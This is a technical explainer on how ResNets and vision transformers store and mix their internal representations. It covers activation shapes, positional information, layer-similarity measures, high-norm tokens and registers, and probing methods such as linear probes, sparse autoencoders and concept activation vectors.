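# How transformers and convolutional networks organise their internal representations

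## What each architecture stores: grids of channels and lists of token vectors

A neural network computes its output in steps called layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer, using weights set during training, to produce new ones. An activation is a number, or an array of numbers, that a layer computes for a given input. All of a layer's activations for one input make up the latent representation at that layer. This representation is learned rather than specified in advance. For example, an image classifier is trained on photographs and labels, and its middle layers come to compute whatever helps produce the correct labels.

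Interpretability research tries to work out what these activations represent, mostly in two families of network. Convolutional networks became the dominant approach to image recognition after 2012. Transformers were developed for language processing, where they underlie today's large language models, and were widely adopted in vision from around 2020. A convolutional network usually holds a grid of positions with a vector at each one, and deeper layers have smaller grids and longer vectors. A standard transformer holds a list of vectors of equal length, and both the number of vectors and their length stay the same from the first layer to the last.

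### A convolutional block

A colour image 224 pixels square enters the network as 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. A convolutional layer slides a small array of weights, called a filter or kernel, across this grid. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. For a 3×3 filter that produces output k at position (i, j), leaving out the constant term:

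y_k(i, j) = Σ_c Σ_a Σ_b w_k,c(a, b) · x_c(i + a, j + b), with a and b running over −1, 0, 1

Here c runs over everything stored at each input position. Each of the layer's many filters produces one channel, which is one of the C values computed at every position. A channel's values over all positions form a grid called a feature map. *Exposing Computer Generated Images by Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) gives the example of a filter specialised in circles, whose feature map marks circles wherever they occur. The filter can detect circles anywhere because the layer uses the same weights at every position. A 3×3 layer with 64 input channels and 64 output channels has 36,864 filter weights, and on a 56×56 grid it applies them at 3,136 positions.

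A normalisation layer usually comes next. For each channel, batch normalisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, both computed over all positions and all images in a batch. It then scales and shifts the channel by learned amounts. The rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), then replaces negative values with zero. To shrink the grid, the network either moves the filter two positions at a time (a stride of 2) or pools, keeping the maximum or average of each small neighbourhood.

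*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the standard example, ResNet-50, which has 50 weighted layers. Each block contains three convolutions, of sizes 1×1, 3×3 and 1×1, and a shortcut adds the block's input x to their result F(x), channel by channel, before a last ReLU. He and colleagues introduced the shortcut because very deep networks were hard to train. Without it, their 34-layer network made more errors than their 18-layer one (28.54% against 27.94%), and with it the 34-layer error fell to 25.03%. The shortcut also matters for interpreting activations, because within a stage of the network it adds channel 17 of one block's output to channel 17 of the next block's result. The ReLU clips this running sum after every block, and where the grid shrinks and the number of channels grows, a learned projection typically replaces the plain shortcut.

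### A transformer block

The Vision Transformer, or ViT, is the easiest transformer to compare with a ResNet because both classify images. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut the image into square patches and treated each patch as a language model treats a piece of text. With patches 16 pixels wide, a 224-pixel image gives (224/16)² = 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 pixel values, which a learned matrix maps to a vector called a token. Every token has the same width d, which is also 768 in ViT-B/16. The network adds a learned vector to each token to mark its position. It also puts an extra token, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The class token corresponds to no patch, and its final state goes to the classifier.

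Every block then does two things to the list z of token vectors:

z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

z_next = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

LN is layer normalisation. Unlike batch normalisation, it normalises each token using the mean and standard deviation of that token's own 768 coordinates, so other images in the batch have no effect.

Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. The layer uses three learned linear maps to compute a query, a key and a value from each token. It compares each token's query with every token's key, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one. These weights determine how much of each value the token receives. Each attention layer in ViT-B/16 has twelve "heads" that do this in parallel. Attention computes its mixing weights separately for each input, whereas a convolution uses the same weights for every image. Attention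 can also connect any two positions at any depth. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token separately. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, and maps the result back to 768.

Since both steps add their output to what was already there, each token carries a running sum through the whole network. Every layer takes its input from this sum, which is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) made it central to their account of how language models work in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream doesn't pass through a ReLU, so its coordinates can be negative, and its width stays constant because no projection changes it.

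### How many numbers each network holds

The sizes follow from the designs. The table gives the output of the blocks for one 224-pixel image.

| Where | Positions | Numbers per position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | 224 × 224 | 3 | 150,528 |
| ResNet-50, stage 1 | 56 × 56 | 256 | 802,816 |
| ResNet-50, stage 2 | 28 × 28 | 512 | 401,408 |
| ResNet-50, stage 3 | 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 200,704 |
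| ResNet-50, stage 4 | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 100,352 |
| ViT-B/16, every block | 197 tokens | 768 | 151,296 |

In ResNet-50, the number of stored values halves from stage to stage. When the grid's sides halve, He and colleagues double the number of filters to keep the computation per layer constant, which leaves a quarter of the positions with twice the channels. The network first produces more than five times as many values as the image contains, and it finishes with two thirds of the image's count. ViT-B/16 stores exactly as many values as the image, plus 768 for the class token, and this total stays the same from block to block.

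The representation changes size inside the blocks. The hidden layer of ViT's MLP holds 197 × 3,072 = 605,184 numbers, four times as many as the residual stream. The 3×3 convolutions in ResNet's first stage operate on only 64 channels, or 200,704 numbers, a quarter of the block's output.

A language transformer stores more numbers per layer for a longer text. Dosovitskiy and colleagues took the dimensions of their Base model directly from BERT, a language transformer that also uses 768 numbers per token at every layer. A ten-token sentence therefore occupies 7,680 numbers per layer, and a 500-token passage occupies 384,000. A larger image also gives ViT more tokens and a ResNet a larger grid, but researchers usually crop images to one size, while texts vary in length.

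All these counts are ceilings. The number of independent coordinates that the activations really need, their intrinsic dimension, is usually far smaller.

### What "the vector" refers to

Papers often refer to "the activation vector" at a layer, which can mean at least three different things. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes a layer of an image network as a cube of activations, with two axes for position and one for channel. The vector can be the whole cube flattened, which has 100,352 entries for the last stage of ResNet-50. It can be all the channels at a single position, which has 2,048 entries. Or it can be the average over all positions, which also has 2,048 entries but describes the image as a whole.

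Which network has the larger representation depends on whether we measure whole layers or single positions. The first stage of ResNet-50 is over five times the size of ViT-B/16's residual stream when we compare whole layers, but only a third as wide at each position (256 against 768). In the last stage, ResNet-50 is smaller by whole layers but wider at each position. A statement such as "transformers have higher-dimensional representations" is therefore neither true nor false until the unit is specified.

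Researchers have turned these grids into vectors in different ways. The *activation atlas*, a map of the patterns in an image network's activations, uses one randomly chosen position from each of a million images. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) treated all the channels at one ResNet position as a "token" to compare with ViT's tokens, and also worked with averages over positions. They worried that the early ResNet stages would look bad just because they have fewer channels, so they tried flattening small patches of the grid into longer vectors before pooling, which helped only slightly.

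The choice also affects how cleanly a representation seems to separate classes. Raghu and colleagues tried to predict an image's class from single patch tokens near the end of a standard ViT, and accuracy was poor. In a ViT trained to classify from the average of its tokens, a single token from the top layers worked about as well as all of them pooled. The standard ViT classifies well from its class token, so testing only single patch tokens would understate how well it represents object classes.

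### Features, directions, probes and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a circle or the fact that a text is in French. Networks do not reliably use the simplest arrangement, which would be one unit per feature. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) cites earlier studies in which several neurons fire together to represent one concept. Researchers therefore also look for directions in activation space that represent features.

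A direction is a vector v of length 1 in the space of activations, and the projection h · v of an activation vector h onto it is the proposed strength of the feature. Suppose a layer has two units and the feature "circle" lies along v = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) then has strength 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, while (4, −3) has strength 0, although its first unit is more active. A single unit is a special case of a direction, such as v = (1, 0) for the first unit. Whether single units deserve special treatment depends on whether the network has a privileged basis, which is a coordinate system that its architecture or training singles out.

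Researchers use a linear probe to find a direction for a property they can already label. They freeze the network, record h for a set of examples, and fit weights w and a constant b so that w · h + b predicts the label. To find a direction for "contains a dog", they might take the pooled activations of 200 photographs, half of them with dogs, and fit the output to +1 for dogs and −1 for the rest. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used this kind of regression, which has an exact solution, with a penalty on large weights as a quick test of their models. A successful probe shows that the property is linearly readable from the activations, but not whether the network uses it.

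Probes need labels, so they only find what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs none. It learns a large dictionary of directions and tries to rebuild each activation vector from just a few of them. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, give the encoder, the decoder and the training loss as follows:

z = ReLU(W_e (h − b_d))

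ĥ = W_d z − b_h

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

If h has n entries, z has m, with m much larger than n. The matrices W_e and W_d and the offsets b_d and b_h are learned. The first term of the loss penalises bad reconstruction. The second adds up the entries of z, and so favours codes in which most entries are zero. Take h = (3, 4) again and a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild h exactly from the first two, with strengths 3 and 4 and a penalty of 7λ, or from the last one alone, with strength 5 and a penalty of 5λ, so the loss is lower with the single direction. Han and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each layer of a vision transformer on 500 million image patches. Each input vector in their experiments was the vector for one token, and a dictionary built that way need not resemble one built from pooled averages.

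### What else differs when people compare the two

Much of what researchers know about convolutional networks comes from image classifiers, and much of what they know about transformers comes from language models. A difference between ResNet-50 and a GPT model could therefore come from the architecture, the modality (pixels or text) or the training objective (naming an object or predicting the next word). Comparing a ResNet with a vision transformer (ViT) removes the difference in modality and, if both are trained to classify, most of the difference in objective.

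Two confounds remain even then, the amount of training data and the output head, and Raghu and colleagues measured both. They compared large ViTs trained on ImageNet, a public set of about 1.3 million photographs, with the same models trained on JFT-300M, a Google collection of some 300 million images. Linear probes on the middle layers were up to 30 percentage points more accurate for the models trained on more data. The output heads differ in that a ResNet classifies from the average over all positions, while a standard ViT classifies from its class token. When Raghu and colleagues trained a ViT with averaging instead, the tokens in its top layers matched their own patches of the image much less closely, as in a ResNet, so part of the apparent difference between the architectures came from their output heads.

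The training recipe also affects accuracy. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) changed a ResNet-50 step by step to make it more like a transformer. Before changing the architecture, they trained it with the longer schedule, optimiser and data augmentation then usual for vision transformers, which raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%.

"A ConvNet for the 2020s" then borrowed design choices from transformers one at a time. The modified network first cuts the image into 4×4 patches. Its spatial filters are larger, at 7×7, and each acts on a single channel, so the network mixes positions and channels in separate steps, as a transformer does. Each block expands its width fourfold in the middle, like a transformer's MLP, and has one GELU and one layer normalisation, where the ResNet block had a ReLU and a batch normalisation for every convolution. The resulting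 network, ConvNeXt, contains no attention. Its smallest version reached 82.0% accuracy on ImageNet, against 81.3% for Swin-T, a transformer that is similar in size and uses similar compute.

Swin-T is also an exception to the contrast in shapes. It restricts attention to local windows and shrinks its grid in four stages, from 56×56 positions with 96 channels to 7×7 with 768. The smallest ConvNeXt has the same grid and channel sizes. Liu and colleagues also built a ConvNeXt that keeps a 14×14 grid with 768 channels at every depth, which is the shape of ViT-B/16's residual stream without the class token. Its accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 81.8% for the ViT. Either kind of network can therefore shrink its grid and add channels in stages or keep both constant, so a finding that depends only on the shape of the activations cannot be attributed to convolution or attention. The near-equal accuracy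 does not show that the two networks store the same features in those 768 channels.

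## How position in the image is stored and mixed from layer to layer

A vision transformer and a suitably built ConvNeXt can both hold arrays of 14×14 positions with 768 numbers each, but they store position differently. A convolutional network stores it in the grid, so if a channel responds to circles, the row and column where it is active give the circle's location. In a vision transformer, a token's place in the list has no effect on the computation once the first block begins, so any information about where its patch lay must be in the token's 768 numbers.

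### Shifting the input of a convolution

A layer f is equivariant to a transformation T if transforming the input transforms the output in the same way, so that f(T x) = T f(x). If the output does not change, so that f(T x) = f(x), the layer is invariant to T. A convolution is equivariant to translation because it uses the same weights at every position.

A one-dimensional case shows this. Take a filter with weights 1, 2 and 1, slide it over eight numbers, and count everything beyond the ends as zero:

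(0, 0, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) → (0, 3, 7, 5, 1, 0, 0, 0)

(0, 0, 0, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0) → (0, 0, 3, 7, 5, 1, 0, 0)

The input moved one place to the right, and so did the output. With a stride of 2, the layer keeps only every other value, and the two outputs become (0, 7, 1, 0) and (0, 3, 5, 0). Neither is a shifted copy of the other. If the input moves two places, the output is (0, 0, 7, 1), which is the first output shifted one place to the right. A strided layer is therefore equivariant only to shifts by multiples of its stride. ResNet-50 shrinks a 224-pixel image to a 7×7 grid, so even if we ignore the borders, its last stage is equivariant only to shifts by multiples of 32 pixels.

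Max pooling instead takes the maximum of each neighbouring pair in the full outputs, which gives (3, 7, 1, 0) before the shift and (0, 7, 5, 0) after it. The peak of 7 stays in place while the values around it change. Pooling thus makes a network partly invariant to small shifts and less precise about location. The average over all positions at the end of a ResNet is the extreme case, since rearranging the 49 positions of the last grid would not change the classifier's input.

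Convolutions have no built-in equivariance to rotation. Image networks partly compensate by learning families of detectors for the same feature at different angles.

### How padding reveals absolute position

Most convolutional networks use zero padding, which counts everything beyond the edge as zero, to keep the output as large as the input. The padding also marks the border. If the same filter processes a uniform input of eight ones, the output is (3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3). A second layer with the same weights turns this into (10, 15, 16, 16, 16, 16, 15, 10). This border effect reaches one position further inward with each layer, and it spreads faster once the grid has shrunk. Without padding, the first layer would output six fours, and the values would not show where the border is.

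Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, measured how much of this signal reaches the features of real networks. They froze two image classifiers, ResNet-152 and VGG16, which has no shortcuts. On top of their feature maps, they trained a single 3×3 convolution, without padding, to output the same left-to-right gradient for every photograph. The convolution failed when trained directly on pixels, with a rank correlation of 0.01 between its output and the target. The correlation was 0.74 with VGG16's features and 0.93 with ResNet-152's. On blank white images it was 0.87 and 0.99, so the convolution could recover position without any scene content.

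When Islam and colleagues removed the padding from VGG16, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.38. The network still used weights learned with padding, so the mismatch may explain part of the fall. But padding also helped when the reader worked from the pixels alone. One ring of zeros raised its correlation to 0.27, and two rings raised it to 0.40. In a 2021 follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues concluded that zero padding drives networks to encode position and that networks without padding do not encode it.

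The reader also predicted position better from deeper features. Its correlation was 0.10 with VGG16's first block alone and 0.66 with the fifth. The fifth block has eight times as many channels as the first, which probably helps, but it also did slightly better than the fourth, which has the same number as the fifth. This matters when interpreting the channels at a single position as a description of content, because in a deep layer they also carry some information about where in the image they are.

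### Shuffling the tokens of a transformer

Attention compares every token with every other and ignores their order. For a list of n tokens, let Q, K and V be the matrices whose rows are their queries, keys and values. The layer computes

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), output = AV

Shuffling the tokens multiplies the input by a permutation matrix P, so the queries, keys and values become PQ, PK and PV. Since softmax works along each row, the attention weights become PAPᵀ, and the output becomes PAPᵀPV = PAV, which is the old output in the new order. Layer normalisation and the MLP process each token separately, so shuffling their inputs also only reorders their outputs. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, describe a transformer without position encodings or masks as permutation equivariant by construction. Language models such as GPT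 break this symmetry by using a mask to stop tokens from attending to later ones.

If we cut a photograph of a face into 196 patches, shuffle them, and feed them to a ViT without position vectors, the output patch tokens change order but keep the same values, and the class token is exactly the same. The network can still compute anything that depends only on the patches' contents, such as whether two patches both contain an eye and whether the eyes have the same colour, but it can't compute whether the eyes are above the mouth.

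A ResNet would respond differently to the shuffled photograph. Its early filters would give the same values inside each patch and new values along the seams. Its later layers combine neighbouring positions, which no longer belong together, so they would not detect a face, although they could still detect skin and hair as textures. If we shuffled the pixels inside each patch instead, both networks would lose the edges and textures. The ViT would lose them because the matrix that turns a patch into a token has separate weights for each pixel.

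In a real ViT, shuffling the patches before the network adds its position vectors changes the result, but shuffling the tokens afterwards does not, because each token keeps its position vector. The network can use position, but it has no built-in equivariance to translation. Moving the image by 16 pixels gives the same patches different position vectors, and moving it by five pixels changes the patches themselves. A ViT therefore has to learn from data that a dog on the left and a dog on the right are the same kind of thing.

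Transformers can learn such symmetries fairly efficiently, at least in a simpler setting. Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained a small transformer on three-dimensional shapes and randomly transformed copies of them, using the coordinates of points as tokens. The transformer needed few copies to become nearly invariant to shifts, rotations and changes of scale, and much of this invariance extended to larger transformations than those used in training. It handled transformations that change angles less well. Because the tokens were points in space rather than image patches, the experiment doesn't show how invariant an ordinary ViT is.

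### Comparing layers at different depths

To find out what these designs lead to after training, researchers need to compare layers of different widths and from different networks. They can't do this unit by unit, because a unit in one network has no counterpart in another. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead measures how similar pairs of inputs are in each layer's representation, then compares those similarities between layers.

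Run m images through both layers and collect the activations in matrices X and Y, with one row per image. The tables K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ then contain the dot product of the activations for every pair of images. Centring the tables gives K′ = HKH and L′ = HLH, where H = I − (1/m)11ᵀ subtracts the mean. With vec listing the entries of a table as one long vector,

HSIC(K, L) = vec(K′) · vec(L′) / (m − 1)²

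CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

HSIC is short for the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion. CKA ranges from 0 to 1, and rotating or uniformly rescaling either layer's activations doesn't change it. Suppose a layer with one unit outputs 1 for each of two dog photographs and −2 for a car photograph. A layer that outputs 5, 5 and −10 for the same photographs has a CKA of 1 with it. A layer that outputs 1, −2 and 1 groups the first dog with the car, and its CKA with the original layer is 0.25. Because CKA is a single number, it can hide differences between layers.

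Raghu and colleagues made the founding comparison of the two architectures using CKA. They compared four vision transformers (ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14, where B, L and H stand for Base, Large and Huge and the number is the patch size) with two convolutional networks, a ResNet-50 and a double-width ResNet-152. Most of the models were trained on JFT-300M.

Raghu and colleagues computed the CKA between all pairs of layers within each network. The ViTs were fairly uniform, with high similarity even between early and late layers. The ResNets fell into stages, and their early layers had little in common with their late ones. They also compared ViT layers with ResNet layers. The lower half of the ResNet's layers (about 60, counting the steps inside each block) resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the ViT's. The upper half resembled about the next third of the ViT. The last third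 of the ViT was unlike anything in the ResNet, probably because those layers mainly work on the class token.

The ViTs' uniformity depends on their skip connections, which add a layer's input z to its result f(z). Raghu and colleagues measured the ratio of their lengths, ‖z‖/‖f(z)‖, in a ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-50. A high ratio means that the layer changes its input little. The ratios were much higher in the ViT. In the first half of the ViT, the layers altered the patch tokens and left the class token almost unchanged, and in the second half this pattern reversed.

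Raghu and colleagues then trained ViTs without skip connections in one block. The layers before that block no longer resembled the layers after it, and removing the connections from a middle block reduced accuracy by 4%. ResNets also have skip connections, but they clip the running sum after each block and change its width between stages, which may be why their layers differ more. The researchers also looked briefly at MLP-Mixer, which mixes information between patches with an MLP instead of attention or the usual convolutions. Its pattern of similarities between layers was closer to the ViT's than to the ResNet's, so attention is probably not necessary for this kind of structure.

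### How far information travels

The receptive field of an activation is the part of the input that can affect it. One 3×3 convolution has a receptive field of 3×3 pixels, two in a row have 5×5, and three have 7×7. After a stride of 2, each further 3×3 layer widens the field by 4 pixels instead of 2. In a ViT, the receptive field covers the whole image after the first attention layer. That is only an upper limit, because the attention weights could still be concentrated on nearby patches.

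Raghu and colleagues measured how local attention is. For each attention head, they averaged the distance between a patch and the patches it attends to, weighted by the attention weights, over 5,000 images. The lowest layers contained both local and global heads, and in the highest layers every head was global. The local heads seem to need enough training data to develop. When trained only on ImageNet, the Large and Huge models did not develop them in their lowest layers and were also much less accurate, though ViT-B/32 did develop them on ImageNet alone. A large ViT may need hundreds of millions of images to learn the locality that is built into a convolutional network.

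Local and global heads also compute different features. Raghu and colleagues grouped the heads of the first block by attention distance and compared each group with the lower layers of a ResNet. The most local heads were the most similar to the ResNet layers, and similarity fell steadily as attention distance grew.

The *effective* receptive field measures how strongly each pixel affects an activation. Raghu and colleagues estimated it from the gradient of the central position's activations with respect to the pixels. In the ResNet it was small and grew gradually with depth. In the ViT it was larger in the lower layers and became much more global about halfway through, but the centre patch still had a strong effect even in late layers. Most of that central effect disappeared when they measured the output of the attention layers before the skip connection added the layer's input. So attention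 brings in information from the whole image, while the skip connection preserves each token's information about its own patch.

### Whether a token still describes its own patch

To test localisation more directly, Raghu and colleagues took the token at one position in the last block and computed its CKA, over many images, with the pixels at each location in the input. In the ViT, tokens from the interior of the image were most similar to their own patches, while tokens from the edge were also similar to patches elsewhere along the edge. In the last stage of a ResNet, the vectors at single positions were about equally similar to all parts of a broad area of the image. Earlier ResNet layers were more localised, but still less so than the ViT.

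Part of this difference comes from the output head, since the ViT that Raghu and colleagues trained with averaging was also much less localised. This is probably because averaging lets the training signal directly push the vector at every position towards information about the class. In a standard ViT, the signal reaches the patch tokens only through attention.

Linear probes show that this happens gradually. In the early layers of the averaging ViT, single tokens were very poor at predicting the class, and they became largely interchangeable only near the end. Single positions in the ResNet changed in much the same way. It is harder to say how much of the difference in localisation comes from the architecture without the reverse experiment, in which a ResNet is trained with a separate class vector.

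### High-norm tokens and registers

Even in a standard ViT, some tokens stop representing their own patches. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed bright spots in the attention maps of DINOv2, a family of vision transformers that Meta trained without labels. The spots coincided with tokens whose norm, or length as a vector, was roughly ten times the usual value. These made up about 2.4% of tokens in the largest model. They emerged around layer 15 of 40 and only after a third of training, mostly on patches that looked like their neighbours, such as plain background.

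Darcet and colleagues used linear probes to test what these tokens contain. The table gives their results for the largest DINOv2 model. In the last two rows, the probe classifies the object or the type of aircraft in a photograph from a single token.

| Probe | Ordinary patch token | High-norm patch token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token's own position, accuracy | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Patch's own pixels, error | 18.4 | 25.2 | – |
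| ImageNet, accuracy | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Aircraft types, accuracy | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |

The high-norm tokens had lost much of the information about their own patches and gained information about the image as a whole. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the network detects patches it doesn't need and reuses their tokens as working memory. They therefore added a few extra tokens with learned starting values, called registers, and discarded them at the output. When they trained models this way, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared and the registers had high norms instead. Aircraft types could be predicted from one register with 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% from high-norm patches in the same model without registers. The ordinary patch tokens held about as much local information as before. Registers raised the score of an object-finding method that uses DINOv2's features from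 35.3% to 55.4% on a standard test, but slightly lowered its score with OpenCLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the high norms to a handful of units. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, the outliers appear after the MLP of layer 6, and fewer than ten of that layer's units are consistently very active on them. The researchers found such units across the early layers. While the network ran, they copied each unit's highest activation to a chosen patch and set the unit to zero everywhere else, and the high-norm token then appeared at that patch. They could also move it to an extra blank token outside the image. In a DINOv2 model, a probe on that extra token reached 84.5% on ImageNet, the same as a probe on the original outliers, compared with 73.3% for an ordinary central patch. The network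 evidently depends on having such a token, but the token's position matters little. When they set the units to zero everywhere, OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy fell by about 20%.

Shifting the image leads to the same conclusion. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) made two crops of each photograph, one patch apart, so that most patches appeared in both. They then compared how the class token in CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with captions, distributed its attention over the shared patches. In the smallest model, attention to the outliers moved by an average of 5.4 patch widths between crops, and attention to the remaining tokens by 2.5. In a larger model, the figures were 4.4 and 1.3. The gap is wider partly because there are few outliers, so a single jump moves a large share of the attention. But the same pixels can produce an outlier in one crop and an ordinary token in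 the other, which violates translation equivariance.

The pattern varies between transformers. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the probes and confirmed the main results for the largest DINOv2 model. They also found outliers in several small models, so size alone does not explain them. In transformers that shrink their grid in stages, such as Swin and PVT, the outliers held different information. Swin's outliers were better than ordinary tokens for reconstructing pixels but worse for predicting position. PVT's were worse than ordinary tokens for classification, but a probe predicted their positions perfectly, perhaps only because they always appear in the same place.

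It is also unclear how closely registers match the outliers they replace. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* treats them as the same behaviour in a new place. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) reports that register features correspond more to high-level visual concepts, and outlier features more to structure and texture. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026), setting the registers to zero drastically reorganised the patch features, but setting the class token to zero barely changed their spatial structure. This test exaggerates how much the patches depend on what the registers contain. A plausible reason is that later layers never receive an all-zero register during training, so the damage may come from the unfamiliar input.

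Removing the high norms does not bring the global information back to the object. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) found the position whose vector was closest in direction to the network's summary of the image (the class token in a ViT, the average over positions in a ResNet). They counted how often this position fell inside the box that annotators had drawn around the object.

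| Training | ResNet | ViT | ViT with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 68.4% | 42.7% | 41.5% |
| DINO (no labels) | 71.1% | 45.3% | – |
| OpenCLIP (captions) | 53.9% | 39.8% | 37.6% |

In the ViTs, the patch that best matched the class token was usually in the background, with or without registers. Yet the evidence for the class came from elsewhere in the image. When Shi and colleagues masked the half of the patches that best matched the class token, the accuracy of a ViT-B/16 did not fall, but masking the worst-matching patches reduced it sharply. They conclude that the network learns during training to copy information about the object into background tokens. This can be true even if those tokens still match their own pixels in Raghu and colleagues' test, since a token for a patch of sky can carry information about both the sky and the bird in front of it.

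The comparison with ResNets again varies both the architecture and the output head, because ResNets average over positions while the ViTs use a class token. Shi and colleagues also changed only the attention, restricting every layer of a small ViT to attention within small windows. The share of images whose best match fell inside the box rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, while classification accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. Long-range attention therefore accounts for some of the displacement, but it also contributes to the network's accuracy.

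## Whether the activations form a vector space in a useful sense

Any list of n real numbers is a point in an n-dimensional vector space. We can add two such lists entry by entry, or multiply one by 3, and get another list of n numbers. ResNet-50's 2,048 pooled activations and a ViT token are vectors in this sense, but a list of house numbers is too, so we learn nothing from this about what the activations represent.

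A network's activations don't fill the vector space they lie in. After a ReLU no entry is negative, so a ResNet block that outputs h for one image can't output −h for another, unless h is zero. Entries in a ViT's residual stream can have either sign, but the average of the vectors for a dog's ear and a car's wheel may not be the vector for any patch of any image.

When researchers treat activations as vectors, they usually have stronger claims in mind:

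- A feature corresponds to a direction.
- The length of the activation along that direction is the feature's strength.
- Features combine by addition.
- The angle between two directions reflects how the features are related.
- A direction has the same meaning at every position, in every context and at every layer.

Each of these can hold while the others fail.

### From word vectors to the linear representation hypothesis

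In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues noticed that, in the word vectors of a recurrent language model, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed vector turned male words into female ones. Researchers tested this with analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what?", which they answered by computing woman − man + king and finding the word whose vector was closest in direction. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, scored 75% on one set of analogies and under 30% on a larger one. The pattern held for some relations but was weak or absent for others.

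In 2022, Elhage and colleagues popularised the linear representation hypothesis, the general claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space. A strong version covers all features, and a weak version covers only some. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because any feature that isn't represented as a direction can be treated as an exception.

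Lee and colleagues therefore propose to fix the network, the layer, the feature and the set of inputs x in advance. The feature is linearly represented there if some matrix W and offset b satisfy

E[loss(W h(x) + b, y(x))] ≤ ε

where h(x) is the activation vector, y(x) is the feature's true value and ε is the error that we are willing to accept. This is a linear probe with an agreed pass mark. To test whether the network also uses the feature, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output.

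Both architectures pass some of these probing tests. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Reizinger and colleagues on ImageNet photographs that people had labelled with attributes such as the object's size and position. Linear decoders predicted these attributes significantly better than chance from the second-to-last layer of both ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Beating chance is a low standard, but the result shows that linearly readable features are not limited to transformers or to text.

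### Concept activation vectors in image classifiers

Researchers were already using directions to interpret image classifiers before the hypothesis became popular for language models. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector. To find one for "striped", we train a linear probe to separate photographs of striped things from random photographs. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to the probe's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples. Anyone can define a concept later with a set of examples, even if the network's designers never thought of it.

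Kim and colleagues then ask whether the concept affects a prediction. For a photograph of a zebra, they compute how fast the network's zebra score s changes when the activation h moves a small distance along v:

S = ∇s(h) · v

If v = (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient is (2, −1), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The final result is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, uses the same idea to test whether the concept "woman" influenced a classifier's score for "doctor".

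This goes further than a probe because it connects the direction to the output. But the gradient only describes the effect of a very small step, and a larger step could have a different effect. The direction also depends on how we turn the grid into a vector. If we flatten the grid, v has separate weights for stripes at the top left and at the bottom right, but if we average over positions first, v has the same weights at every position.

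### Measuring a feature and changing it

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three things that people mean by a linear representation. Pairs such as king and queen, or man and woman, may all differ along one line. A linear probe may be able to measure the concept. Or adding a vector may change the concept and leave others alone. Park and colleagues prove how these are related at the last layer of a language model, where the model compares a vector λ(x) for the text so far with a vector γ(y) for each word y:

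P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

Suppose all the male–female pairs differ along one direction γ_W. Taking logarithms then gives

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α λ · γ_W

where α is a positive number that depends on the pair. The direction that separates the words is therefore also the direction along which we can measure the concept in λ.

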